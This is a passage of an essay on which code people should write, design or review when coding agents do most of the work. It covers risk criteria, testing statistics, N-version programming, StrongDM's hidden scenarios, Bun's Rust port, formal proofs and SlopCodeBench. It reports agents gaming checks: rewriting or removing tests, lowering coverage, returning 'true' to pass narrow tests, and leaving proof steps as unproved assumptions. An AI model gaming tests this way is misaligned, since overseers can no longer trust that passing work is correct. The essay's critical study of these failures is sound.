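- **Rules that decide about people.** The invented council's program ranked families lower for moving house, and nobody at the council had chosen that rule.
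- **Tests and access rules that judge the agent's work.** An agent that may edit a test can make wrong code pass. Osmani has seen agents change a program's behaviour and then rewrite the test to match. He also warns about changes that remove tests or lower the required coverage, which is the share of the code that tests must run. Test code is the minimum that Böckeler wants to stay on top of.

The last kind is easy to overlook because no part of the product uses these tests. But if the agent weakens them, the team loses its protection against faults in all the other modules.

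Marking the shop's modules gives this result:

| Module | Modules that depend on it | Other reason to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| `money` | 5 | none |
| `orders` | 3 | stores customers' records |
| `tax` | 1 | a mistake is hard to notice |
| `checkout` | 0 | charges cards |
| `refunds` | 0 | pays money out |
| `report` | 0 | none |

Only `report` can do without a person's attention, so choosing between whole modules seems useless, and the team needs to look inside them instead. Most of `refunds` consists of forms and messages, and perhaps forty lines decide whether to pay and how much. If the team moves those lines into their own module, the code that needs a person's attention will be short enough for someone to give it that attention.

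### When the criteria disagree

One way to settle conflicts between criteria is to go by the one that indicates the most risk. *Vibe-Coding Risk Radar*, an open-source tool for classifying AI-written code, scores the type of code, the safety of its programming language, where it runs, how sensitive its data are, and how much damage a failure could do. It then uses the highest score as the overall risk level. Averaging the scores would be dangerous, because a script that scores 1 on four measures and 5 on the last would average only 1.8, even if that 5 meant it could erase every customer's records.

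Such a script is the clearest case in which lifetime and harm conflict. In April 2022, before coding agents were in use, the software company Atlassian ran a clean-up job to delete an old app from its customers' sites (Atlassian, 2022). The job needed a list of identifiers for the app, but one team sent another the identifiers of whole sites. The deletion interface accepted either kind and did not check that the request was correct. The job deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

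Colleagues had reviewed the script, focusing on which part of the system it called and how. Atlassian had also tested it on a trial system, where the wrong identifiers didn't exist, and then run it successfully on 30 real sites for which the list was correct. Monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions followed a standard procedure. Requiring a human to write or review every dangerous script would not have prevented the deletions, because people had already written and reviewed this one.

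They would have done better to focus on the interface. If it had required every request to specify whether to delete an app or a site, it could have rejected the mistaken list. Atlassian's main remedy was to require soft deletion, in which a system first marks data as deleted and keeps it for a while. With both protections in place, it would matter much less whether anyone had read the next clean-up script. Removing code's power to do harm can therefore satisfy the harm criterion with less work, and more reliably, than reading the code more closely.

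The criteria conflict in the opposite way for a sales report page that a company keeps for eight years. By the lifetime criterion, somebody should understand the page, but nothing depends on it and it can't change any data. I think the lifetime criterion is wrong here. Long-lived code takes a lot of work when it has to be changed repeatedly, and one of the questions in Phoenix's other essay is how often he will need to patch the code. If the page hardly ever changes, and an agent could replace it in an afternoon, the team can leave the code unread and compare the page's totals with the accounts. Someone still has to define "sales", such as whether the figure includes returned goods. And if the company starts using the page to set bonuses, the code becomes a rule for making decisions about people.

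A cryptographic routine is critical by almost any standard, because a mistake could expose every customer's messages without anyone noticing. Many ciphers need a fresh number for each message. A routine that reuses the same number still decrypts every message correctly, so it passes the obvious test, but someone who intercepts two messages may be able to work out parts of both. A rule that people should write all critical code themselves would require the shop's programmer to write this routine by hand, which would probably be the worst choice available.

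The shop should use an established library that specialists have written and tried to break for years. The designer Matt Webb, quoted in Willison (2026), argues in general for good libraries that handle the hard problems and whose interfaces make the right way the easy way. Schluntz hopes for systems in which the login and payment parts come ready-made and an agent fills in only the pages around them. The shop still has to decide what to encrypt, who holds the keys and whether to trust the library's maintainers. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro want a person to notice every new dependency because each one requires that decision about trust.

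### Whether critical code needs a human author

The cryptographic case suggests a wider objection to reserving critical code for people. Code is critical when mistakes in it would do serious harm, which is a reason to have it written by whoever makes the fewest mistakes. That isn't obviously a person. People made the mistakes in Horizon and in Atlassian's deletion interface. Login code is often among the most critical parts of a system, but it is also on Phoenix's list of code that agents have seen many times. An agent may well write it better than a tired programmer who writes one login system every three years.

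The figures Osmani collects suggest the opposite. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, studied 470 changes to open-source projects in December 2025. The 320 changes written with AI had about 1.7 times as many issues per change as the 150 that people wrote alone. Logic errors were about 75% more common, and security issues 1.5 to 2 times as common. Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that incidents per merged change more than tripled as their teams moved from low to high use of AI.

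These numbers are a reason for caution, but they don't show whether people or AI should write a login system. Osmani notes that both companies sell products in this market. CodeRabbit's study compares code written by people and AI together with code written by people alone, and it predates the models that programmers now use. The people who chose to use AI may also have been doing different work. The teams Faros studied merged far more code and skipped more reviews, either of which could raise the number of incidents. A useful test would give people and current agents the same login and payment tasks and have independent experts attack the results.

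Zechner accepts that people make mistakes too, but says they make them slowly enough to notice the pain and clean up. Suppose a programmer writes 200 lines a day with one fault in every 100 lines, while agents write 4,000 lines a day with one in every 200. The agents make half as many faults per line, but they add 20 faults a day and the programmer adds two. This is a strong argument for limiting how much code a team accepts, but it doesn't settle who should write a particular payment module, because the module is the same size either way. In a 300-line module, the programmer would leave about three faults and the agents one or two.

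So the case for having a person write the code has to include something besides quality that the team gets from the writing, such as someone who chose the rules deliberately and knows where they are. A team can also get that by having a person design or review the code.

### Reserving authorship, design or review

A team can have a person design the code, which is a middle option between writing it and reviewing it. The person specifies the data, the interfaces and the invariants, and an agent writes code that fits them.

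Phoenix uses his slideshow program to show what reserving design for humans involves. He approves or rejects the idea, then the plan for the images, then the finished images, and a rejection sends the work back to the right earlier stage. If he delegated a program like this, he would first write down every state the work can be in, every event that can happen and every action the program can take. The agent would then fill in the code for each combination. He says that this takes about as much thought as writing the program by hand, and that he can read the result because its structure is his own. A vague request to "build an approval process" would let the agent choose the states, events and actions.

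Some developers do the design themselves and largely give up review. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who releases about 40 changes a day. Chen writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel, and relies on an automatic check before merging code. Osmani warns that Chen works alone and isn't building on a ten-year-old system. At Oxide, by contrast, engineers may generate code, but the engineer responsible must review it before asking a colleague to review it.

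In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Kief Morris (2026) thinks that people should mostly stop inspecting code line by line. If an agent produces bad code, he would change the specifications, checks and instructions that led to it, to improve the next result. For work that agents do repeatedly, this is probably a better use of time than correcting the same mistake again. It helps less with a one-time change to a live database, because a mistake would do its damage before anyone improved the instructions. Morris's approach also relies on the checks, so somebody has to understand them.

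A team could put the criteria in this order:

1. **Limit the harm.** Ask what the code could do at its worst, and remove any power it doesn't need. This comes first because it may make a closer look unnecessary.
2. **Look for a proven component.** If one exists, a person chooses it and decides how to use it. This keeps a critical part from becoming a home-made one.
3. **Reserve the design of whatever others build on.** A high dependency count, frequent change or a stored data format all make a poor structure expensive to correct. None of them requires a person to write the code behind the interface.
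4. **Reserve the rules that someone could dispute.** A person decides who gets a refund or who may see a record, and writes down the reason. The agent can turn that decision into code.
5. **Reserve review where a serious mistake would go unnoticed.** Someone who knows the subject reads the code, unless an independent check can expose the mistake. Security boundaries, irreversible actions and changes to the tests usually belong here. The agent shouldn't be able to approve these changes or alter the check.
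6. **Reserve authorship where the rule is still unclear.** Sometimes a programmer discovers what the rule should be only by trying to write it. This happens mostly in the unusual code at the centre of a product, where neither a library nor an agent's training data offers much guidance.
7. **Give the rest to agents.** A report page, an experiment or a mechanical translation can go unread if the earlier steps found nothing to reserve and its results are easy to check.

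Under this order, harm is mostly a reason for limits and review, while a long life or many dependants are mostly reasons for people to design the code. Few criteria are direct reasons for people to write it themselves. Zechner would probably have people write more of it, since he thinks they understand an architecture better when they have written it. Programmers may also write code by hand because they enjoy it, whether or not any of these criteria apply.

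The shop's tax calculation reaches the fourth step. A person has to find out what the tax rules require, decide when to round, and record why, because the tax office or a customer could dispute the answer. The accountant's examples can then catch most arithmetic mistakes. Once the shop has the recorded decisions and the examples, it makes little difference whether a person or an agent writes the ten lines that calculate the tax.

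## What evidence is enough for code nobody reads

The accountant might supply twenty worked examples to test the shop's tax calculation. Whether these tests can replace reading the code depends on how strongly twenty right answers suggest that the next one will be right too. A team can also compare the program's results with those of an older program that does the same job, or have the agent write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

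### What a clean run of tests establishes

If a program mishandles a fraction p of its requests, a tester who draws n requests at random from the same stream has a (1 − p)^n chance of seeing no failure. Failure is treated as random because nobody knows which request will come next, even though the program itself isn't random. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used this model for flight software.

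After a clean run, the tester wants to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value is easy to find, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small:

```
(1 − p)^n       = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p)   = ln 0.05, or about −3
p               = about 3/n
```

If a program passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns that it also matters how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

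If a program handles 30,000 test requests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, though it may well be zero. At a million requests a day, the higher rate would mean 100 failures a day.

A team can also work backwards from the harm it would tolerate. A shop that takes 1,000 orders a day and would accept one wrong charge a month needs a failure rate below 1 in 30,000, and showing that takes 90,000 tests without a failure. A computer can run those in minutes if something can supply the right answer to each one. The accountant's examples are far too few to show this, since twenty random orders could all pass even if the failure rate were 14%. But the accountant chooses examples using knowledge of where errors are likely, such as when rounding half a cent.

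Aircraft makers have a much harder target for some critical equipment, which must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that takes three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average for one copy to fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also considered fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

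Testing can go much faster than real use when a program rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could reach the same standard after about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, its chance of running for another s hours without failing is roughly t/(t + s). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting a second year, but only a 10% chance of lasting nine more. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, says that cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests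 feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation and the source of right answers can be trusted, and running more tests doesn't reduce that doubt. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The shop doesn't need one failure in a billion hours, so none of this stops it from relying on tests. But the 3/n rule holds only under certain conditions, and teams that use coding agents can easily break them:

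- **The tests resemble real use.** Thirty thousand ordinary orders reveal little about refunds, and even less about attacks.
- **Something notices every failure.** A test that only checks whether the program crashed will count a wrong tax as a success.
- **The agent hasn't worked from these tests.** If an agent keeps editing its code until all 30,000 tests pass, a clean run was bound to come eventually and is poor evidence about other requests. The team needs fresh tests for the finished version.
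- **The program stays the same.** When an agent regenerates the code, the result is a new program and the count starts again from zero. If an outer loop replaces a program every hour, and the program serves a million requests a day, each version handles about 42,000 requests. Even a clean hour would leave room for one failure in 14,000. The team can rebuild the count by replaying saved requests, provided that it knows the right answers.

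Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in March 2026 on a study in which four open-source maintainers reviewed nearly 300 patches from coding agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject good human work. Some of these patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others were just poorly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to the reviews, so current agents would probably do better in practice.

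### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

A team that can't run enough tests might use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion.

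In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

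Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. That fits the 3/n rule, under which 200 tests without a failure imply a failure rate below 1.5%. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some inputs, eight of them failed.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli say that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how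 the programmers worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The agents wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the acceptance tests. The blog post Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares how often at least two programs failed on the same input in each experiment, out of a million inputs:

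| Authors and language | Programs tested | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 13 | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 18 | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 17 | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs had fewer shared failures than the students' programs, but there were also fewer agent programs, and professional programmers might have done better than students. In Pascal and Rust, the agents' programs failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. The totals for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that the agents misunderstood the problem in the same ways whatever language they used. The shared specification may be part of the cause, though according to Shape of Code, no published study appears to have tested this. The experiment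 covers only one small program, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other software.

Language models also share mistakes outside programming. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model to review code therefore helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

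Suppose that 5% of an agent's changes are faulty and a reviewing agent catches 90% of the faults. Then 0.5% of the changes are faulty and get through. Now suppose that 30% of the faults are invisible to both agents, perhaps because both misread a tax rule in the same way, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the others:

```
invisible to both:     5% × 30%          = 1.50%
visible but missed:    5% × 70% × 10%    = 0.35%
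faults that remain:                        1.85%
```

That is nearly four times as many. If the team adds a second reviewing agent with the same blind spots, the total falls only to about 1.54%, even if that agent catches 90% of the visible faults that the first one missed. Adding more such reviewers will never bring it below 1.5%. The team needs a check that draws on different knowledge, such as the accountant's examples or the bank's own record of what customers paid.

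Testing can't easily show that two versions of a program are free of shared faults either. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a team could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's AI team, which forbids people to write or review code, soon found that its agents were cheating on their tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, a line that returns "yes" whatever the input. This code passes a narrow test that expects a "yes" but does nothing useful.

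McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. People and agents prepare scenarios, which are stories about what a user wants to do. In one, a new employee might need access to the right Slack channels.
2. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the project's files, where the coding agents can't see or change them.
3. Simulated users act out the scenarios against copies of Slack, Google Docs and four other services that the product works with.
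4. A language model judges whether each attempt would have satisfied the user. The team calls the fraction that would have done so "satisfaction".
5. The agents keep working on the code until the results are good enough.

The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that agents built the copies from the services' public documentation. The copies' creator, Jay Taylor, aimed for complete compatibility with the most popular published libraries for connecting to each service. This is a sensible check because those libraries have to work with the real service, so running them against a copy can reveal where the agents misread the documentation.

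Hiding the scenarios keeps agents from writing code to fit them. This protection weakens each time the team sends a failure back for repair, because the failure reveals something about the scenario behind it. The 3/n rule also requires different scenarios, so running the same 200 a thousand times doesn't count as running 200,000.

Stanford Law School objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges whether it works, so both may miss the same fault. It adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. Satisfaction is also an odd measure for software that controls access, because a user who gets too much access will still be satisfied. The scenarios would have to include many users who should be refused access.

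Little is known about how well this has worked. Three people had impressive demonstrations running within three months, and the team has released a system of about 32,000 lines of code that stores agents' conversations. But McCarthy gives no figures for faults, security incidents or customers' experience. He recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price. StrongDM has shown that a small team can build substantial software this way, but it has not yet shown that the software is safe enough to control access to other companies' systems.

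### An old program as the answer key

When Jarred Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust, the new program's output could be checked against the old one's. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun had repeated memory faults, many of which Rust's compiler rejects. Sumner had agents translate all 1,448 Zig files as literally as possible, keeping the same structure, so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new code.

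Two other agents reviewed each agent's work. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. All the agents ran the same model, Claude, but the reviewers still caught real faults, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice. Separating the reviewer from the author evidently removes some shared mistakes, even if it can't remove those that come from the model.

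Before Sumner merged the new code, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and nobody had skipped or deleted any. On one version of Linux, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing 1.39 million checks. Sumner confirmed the tests had run. He also read a lot of the Rust code side by side with the Zig, so the port wasn't entirely unread.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

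- **A step that disappeared.** An assertion is a line that stops the program if something isn't as expected. One of Bun's assertions also did some work, adding a file to the list that the program reloads when a developer edits it. In Zig this always happened. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished product, and the work disappeared with it. The builds that developers use for debugging worked perfectly.
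- **A forgotten placeholder.** The old program could keep track of 8.4 million long file names. An agent left a temporary value in the new code, which cut the limit to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. This also exposed a mistake that the port had copied faithfully from the Zig code.
- **An odd byte.** Given a certain kind of text with one stray byte at the end, the old program ignored the byte and the new one crashed.

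If the 1.39 million checks had been a random sample of what people do with Bun, they would have shown that the failure rate was below about two in a million. But programmers wrote each check for a case they had thought of, and those cases didn't include these.

A test suite can also preserve behavior that nobody wants. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, which the old version couldn't handle. The Rust version failed the test because it used less memory per level and could read the file.

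Since the merge, a program has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on varied input about 100 billion times. This kind of testing mostly finds crashes. Here it has led to around 15 proposed fixes, and a person reviews each one. Bun has also had 11 rounds of automated security review. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, though some of those fixes came from later work on the Rust code.

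Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes both Claude and Bun, so he has an interest in the outcome. Willison checked part of the story and found the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code in July. Bun's developers hadn't yet put it in a regular release then, so the 19 faults are what people had found in less than two months of limited use.

For a literal translation with a very thorough test suite, comparing the new program with the old one can replace most of the reading. A team with less thorough tests can run both programs on the same saved requests and look at every difference. The shop could do this with last year's orders if it replaced its tax code. But the comparison would miss any tax errors the new program copied from the old one, and a shop with no old program would have nothing to compare.

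### Reading the specification instead of the code

Ninety thousand tests leave out every other order the shop might receive, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Suppose the shop must never refund more than a customer has paid. In the specification below, `refunded` is what the customer has already got back, `amount` is the new request, and `new_refunded` is the total afterwards:

```
given:     0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid   and   amount ≥ 0
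promise:   refunded ≤ new_refunded ≤ paid
```

An agent writes code that issues a refund only if `refunded + amount` is no more than `paid`. We can prove that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid, however many requests arrive. Every order starts with nothing refunded, so the total starts within the limit. Each request then either leaves the total unchanged or raises it to `refunded + amount`, which the code has just checked against the limit.

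An agent would write this proof in a formal language such as Dafny or Lean, and a program called a proof checker would verify every step. People then have to read only the two lines of the specification, not the code or the proof. If the agent later rewrites the code, it has to supply a new proof, but the checker can verify it straight away, so nobody has to build up a new record of successful trials.

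Proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct. The proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. Agents may change this. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) gave existing language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust that supports proofs, and 27% in Lean. Another 2025 benchmark, *VERINA*, also had models write the specifications. The best model wrote correct and complete specifications for only about half of the tasks, and proved fewer than 5% of its programs on the first attempt.

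Models have improved a lot since then. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on the Lean language, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that, for files below a certain size, decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Anyone can understand that specification without reading the code.

### What a proof leaves out

A program that doesn't compress anything would satisfy the same specification, because it too returns the original file. Refund code that refuses every request also satisfies the shop's rule never to refund too much. The shop needs another line requiring the code to pay when the request is within the limit, and even then the specification doesn't require the money to go to the right card. Agents can exploit such gaps, much as StrongDM's did with `return true`. They can also leave a step of the proof as an unproved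 assumption. Checkers can list these assumptions, but someone has to read the list and confirm that the agent hasn't weakened the specification.

A proof also relies on assumptions about everything around the proved code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were where proved code met unproved code, for instance where a system read from a disk or network that didn't behave as the proof assumed. None was in the proved protocols, the rules the machines use to coordinate their work.

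Claude's compression library had the same weakness. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan used an agent to test it with more than 100 million inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the proved code, but found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program depends on. It also found a way to crash the library's archive-reading code, which nobody had proved correct.

Both cases are encouraging about the proved code itself, and they suggest that a team should focus its testing on that code's boundary and surroundings. It would help to know how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this evidence. They regard a proof as evidence about the chance that a program has no faults at all, which is different from evidence of a low failure rate. It is hard to justify 99% confidence that the specification,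 proof and surrounding software are all sound, but a team that can do so can claim at least a 99% chance that the program will never fail, however long it runs.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that a proof could justify confidence in a program. They argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used the result in their own work. Many published proofs turn out to be wrong during this process. They argued that proofs about programs don't get this scrutiny, because they are long, tedious and of no interest to anyone else, so nobody will read or discuss them. They also expected the specification of a real program to be long and complicated, and to keep changing.

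The usual reply is that a machine can now check the proof. A proof checker can rely on a core small enough for experts to study, and thousands of people use the same core for unrelated proofs, so it gets scrutiny that no single proof about a program would. An agent's proof can then be long and tedious, because no person has to read it.

Practical evidence also supports this reply. Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found faults in every one (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). One of these was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. Its faults were in the parts without a proof. After its developers fixed them, about six years of computing time revealed no further case in which it translated a program wrongly.

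The replies don't answer every objection that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised. Mathematicians who discuss a proof learn why the theorem is true, whereas a checker only confirms that each step is valid. A team that relies on the checker still won't know how its code works, which will matter if someone asks for a change that the specification doesn't cover. The objection about specifications also still applies to programs whose rules run to hundreds of pages. For the refund code, though, the lines that matter are few enough for the shop's accountant to read and dispute.

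## Code that looks robust and is harder to understand

The accountant can dispute a rule only if it is explicit in the code. The agent-written code that Ronacher complains about seldom has explicit rules. It is defensive, meaning it handles bad input or a bad state with checks and fallbacks instead of preventing them.

Ronacher describes how unnecessary defences build up in code. When a program fails, for example by crashing on a missing value, the model adds a defence at that spot, usually a substitute value, without tracing why the value was missing. The crash stops and the tests pass. An outer loop then finds the next failure, and the agent adds another defence. Each one is small and easy to justify, and the program crashes a little less every time. But anyone who reads the code later has to work out which of the errors can actually happen. Ronacher finds that models go on handling an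 error even after someone has made it impossible. He also worries about what inexperienced programmers learn from these tools, because the models produce convincing justifications for their choices.

In June 2026 he thought hands-off tools were producing worse code than he and his colleagues had been getting the previous autumn. An agent now worked alone for half an hour or more on problems where a person would previously have stepped in.

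### One missing currency

Suppose the shop now sells in dollars and euros, and a few of its stored orders have no currency. The program that prints receipts crashes on one of them. An agent fixes the crash, and later does the same for refunds and for the sales report:

```
# Version A
currency = order.get("currency", "USD")       # receipts

currency = order.get("currency") or "USD"     # refunds

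try:                                          # sales report
    currency = order["currency"]
except KeyError:
    currency = "USD"
```

All three pieces of code assume dollars when the currency is missing. Version B changes the database instead, so that it refuses any order without one of the two currencies:

```
-- Version B
CREATE TABLE orders (
    id        INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
    amount    INTEGER NOT NULL,     -- in cents
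    currency  TEXT NOT NULL CHECK (currency IN ('USD', 'EUR'))
);
```

Receipts, refunds and the report can then simply use `order["currency"]`, because every stored order has one.

Now the shop adds a new checkout page, and the page has a bug. It saves each order without a currency and then charges the card. A customer in Berlin buys a coat for €100, at a time when a euro is worth $1.10. Under version A, this happens:

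1. The database stores an amount of 10,000 cents and no currency.
2. The receipt says $100. The customer may not notice.
3. The customer returns the coat for store credit. The refund code saves a credit of $100, although the coat cost the equivalent of $110.
4. The sales report counts the coat as $100 and saves the day's total in the accounts, which are now $10 too low.

Nothing has crashed, and the credit and the total both have a currency, so neither shows that it was based on a guess. If someone corrects the order next month, both will still be wrong. With 50 such orders a day, the daily sales figures would be $500 too low.

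Under version B, the database rejects the order at the first step. The customer sees an error page before paying, and the shop loses this sale and any others until someone fixes the page. But the error message shows that the currency is missing, so the repair will probably take minutes.

Version A can still look better in testing. If the test suite gives each of the three pieces of code an order without a currency and checks that it doesn't crash, version A passes all three tests and version B fails them. Both versions pass the tests with ordinary orders. An outer loop that selects for more passed tests or fewer crashes in real use would choose version A. A test that checks that the code refuses to save an order without a currency would favour version B, but somebody has to decide first that such orders should be refused.

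Version A is also harder to change. Its three fallbacks look equivalent, but if an order has a blank currency rather than a missing one, the refund code's fallback uses dollars and the other two pass on the blank. Someone who reads the refund code also can't tell whether orders without a currency still occur or whether the agent added the fallback only as a precaution.

Version B takes some work as well. The shop has to fill in the currency on its old orders before the database will accept the new rule. Orders from before the shop opened in Europe were in dollars, but it has to look up the rest in the bank's records. The rule also can't catch a page that sends the wrong currency.

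### What SlopCodeBench measured

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether code gets worse as agents keep adding to it. It gave 15 models 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent has to extend its own earlier program. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, patterns that match the structure of code, and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote Python-specific code into every function will have to rewrite a lot of it at the second checkpoint.

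The agent gets a description and some examples but never sees the tests. At each checkpoint, it starts a new session with the files but no memory of writing them.

Orlanski and colleagues used two measures of quality. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is normally one more than the number of decisions in it. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns:

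```
mass of a function  =  CC × √(lines of code)

erosion    =  mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

verbosity  =  lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines
```

Take an invented search program with three functions:

```
search    CC 20, 100 lines    20 × 10  =  200
read      CC  5,  16 lines     5 ×  4  =   20
print     CC  6,  25 lines     6 ×  5  =   30

erosion   =  200 / 250  =  0.80
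```

Suppose the whole program has 150 lines, of which 40 match a wasteful pattern and 30 are duplicates. If 10 lines are both, they count once, so the verbosity is 60/150, or 0.40.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth checkpoint the function had 240 lines, and Claude had replaced the library with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

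No agent solved a whole problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. That figure is low partly because each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier ones, so a mistake left unrepaired causes the agent to fail every later checkpoint too.

Orlanski and colleagues then applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 changes from the history of each:

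| | Agents | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The agents' code was thus 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The rates of increase are harder to compare, because a checkpoint always adds a feature, while the step between two sampled changes in a repository might be one corrected line or a year's work. People's code usually became more verbose too, but more slowly. The agents were also told only to satisfy the specification, while the maintainers of a public project have reasons to keep it tidy.

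Asking for tidier code helped at the start. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that told agents to plan first and another that listed habits to avoid, including unusual defensive checks. Verbosity began up to 35% lower and erosion up to 62% lower, though the abstract gives the improvement as up to a third for both, which matches only the verbosity result. With the list of habits, erosion averaged 34% to 58% lower over whole runs, depending on the model. The code still got worse at about the same rate as without these prompts, except that GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last checkpoints when it had the list. The prompts also raised costs by about 12% and reduced the share of checkpoints that passed every test by two to four percentage points.

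### Lower scores and simpler code

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public leaderboard for the same benchmark, includes runs with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models released after GPT-5.5. Their erosion ranges from 0.47 to 0.79, so even the best is well above the average of the open-source repositories. Their verbosity ranges from 0.16 to 0.39, and one Astra run is slightly less verbose than those repositories. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 at a higher effort setting, while the cost per checkpoint rose from about $1 to $4. The leaderboard gives only an average for each run, so it doesn't show whether these models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

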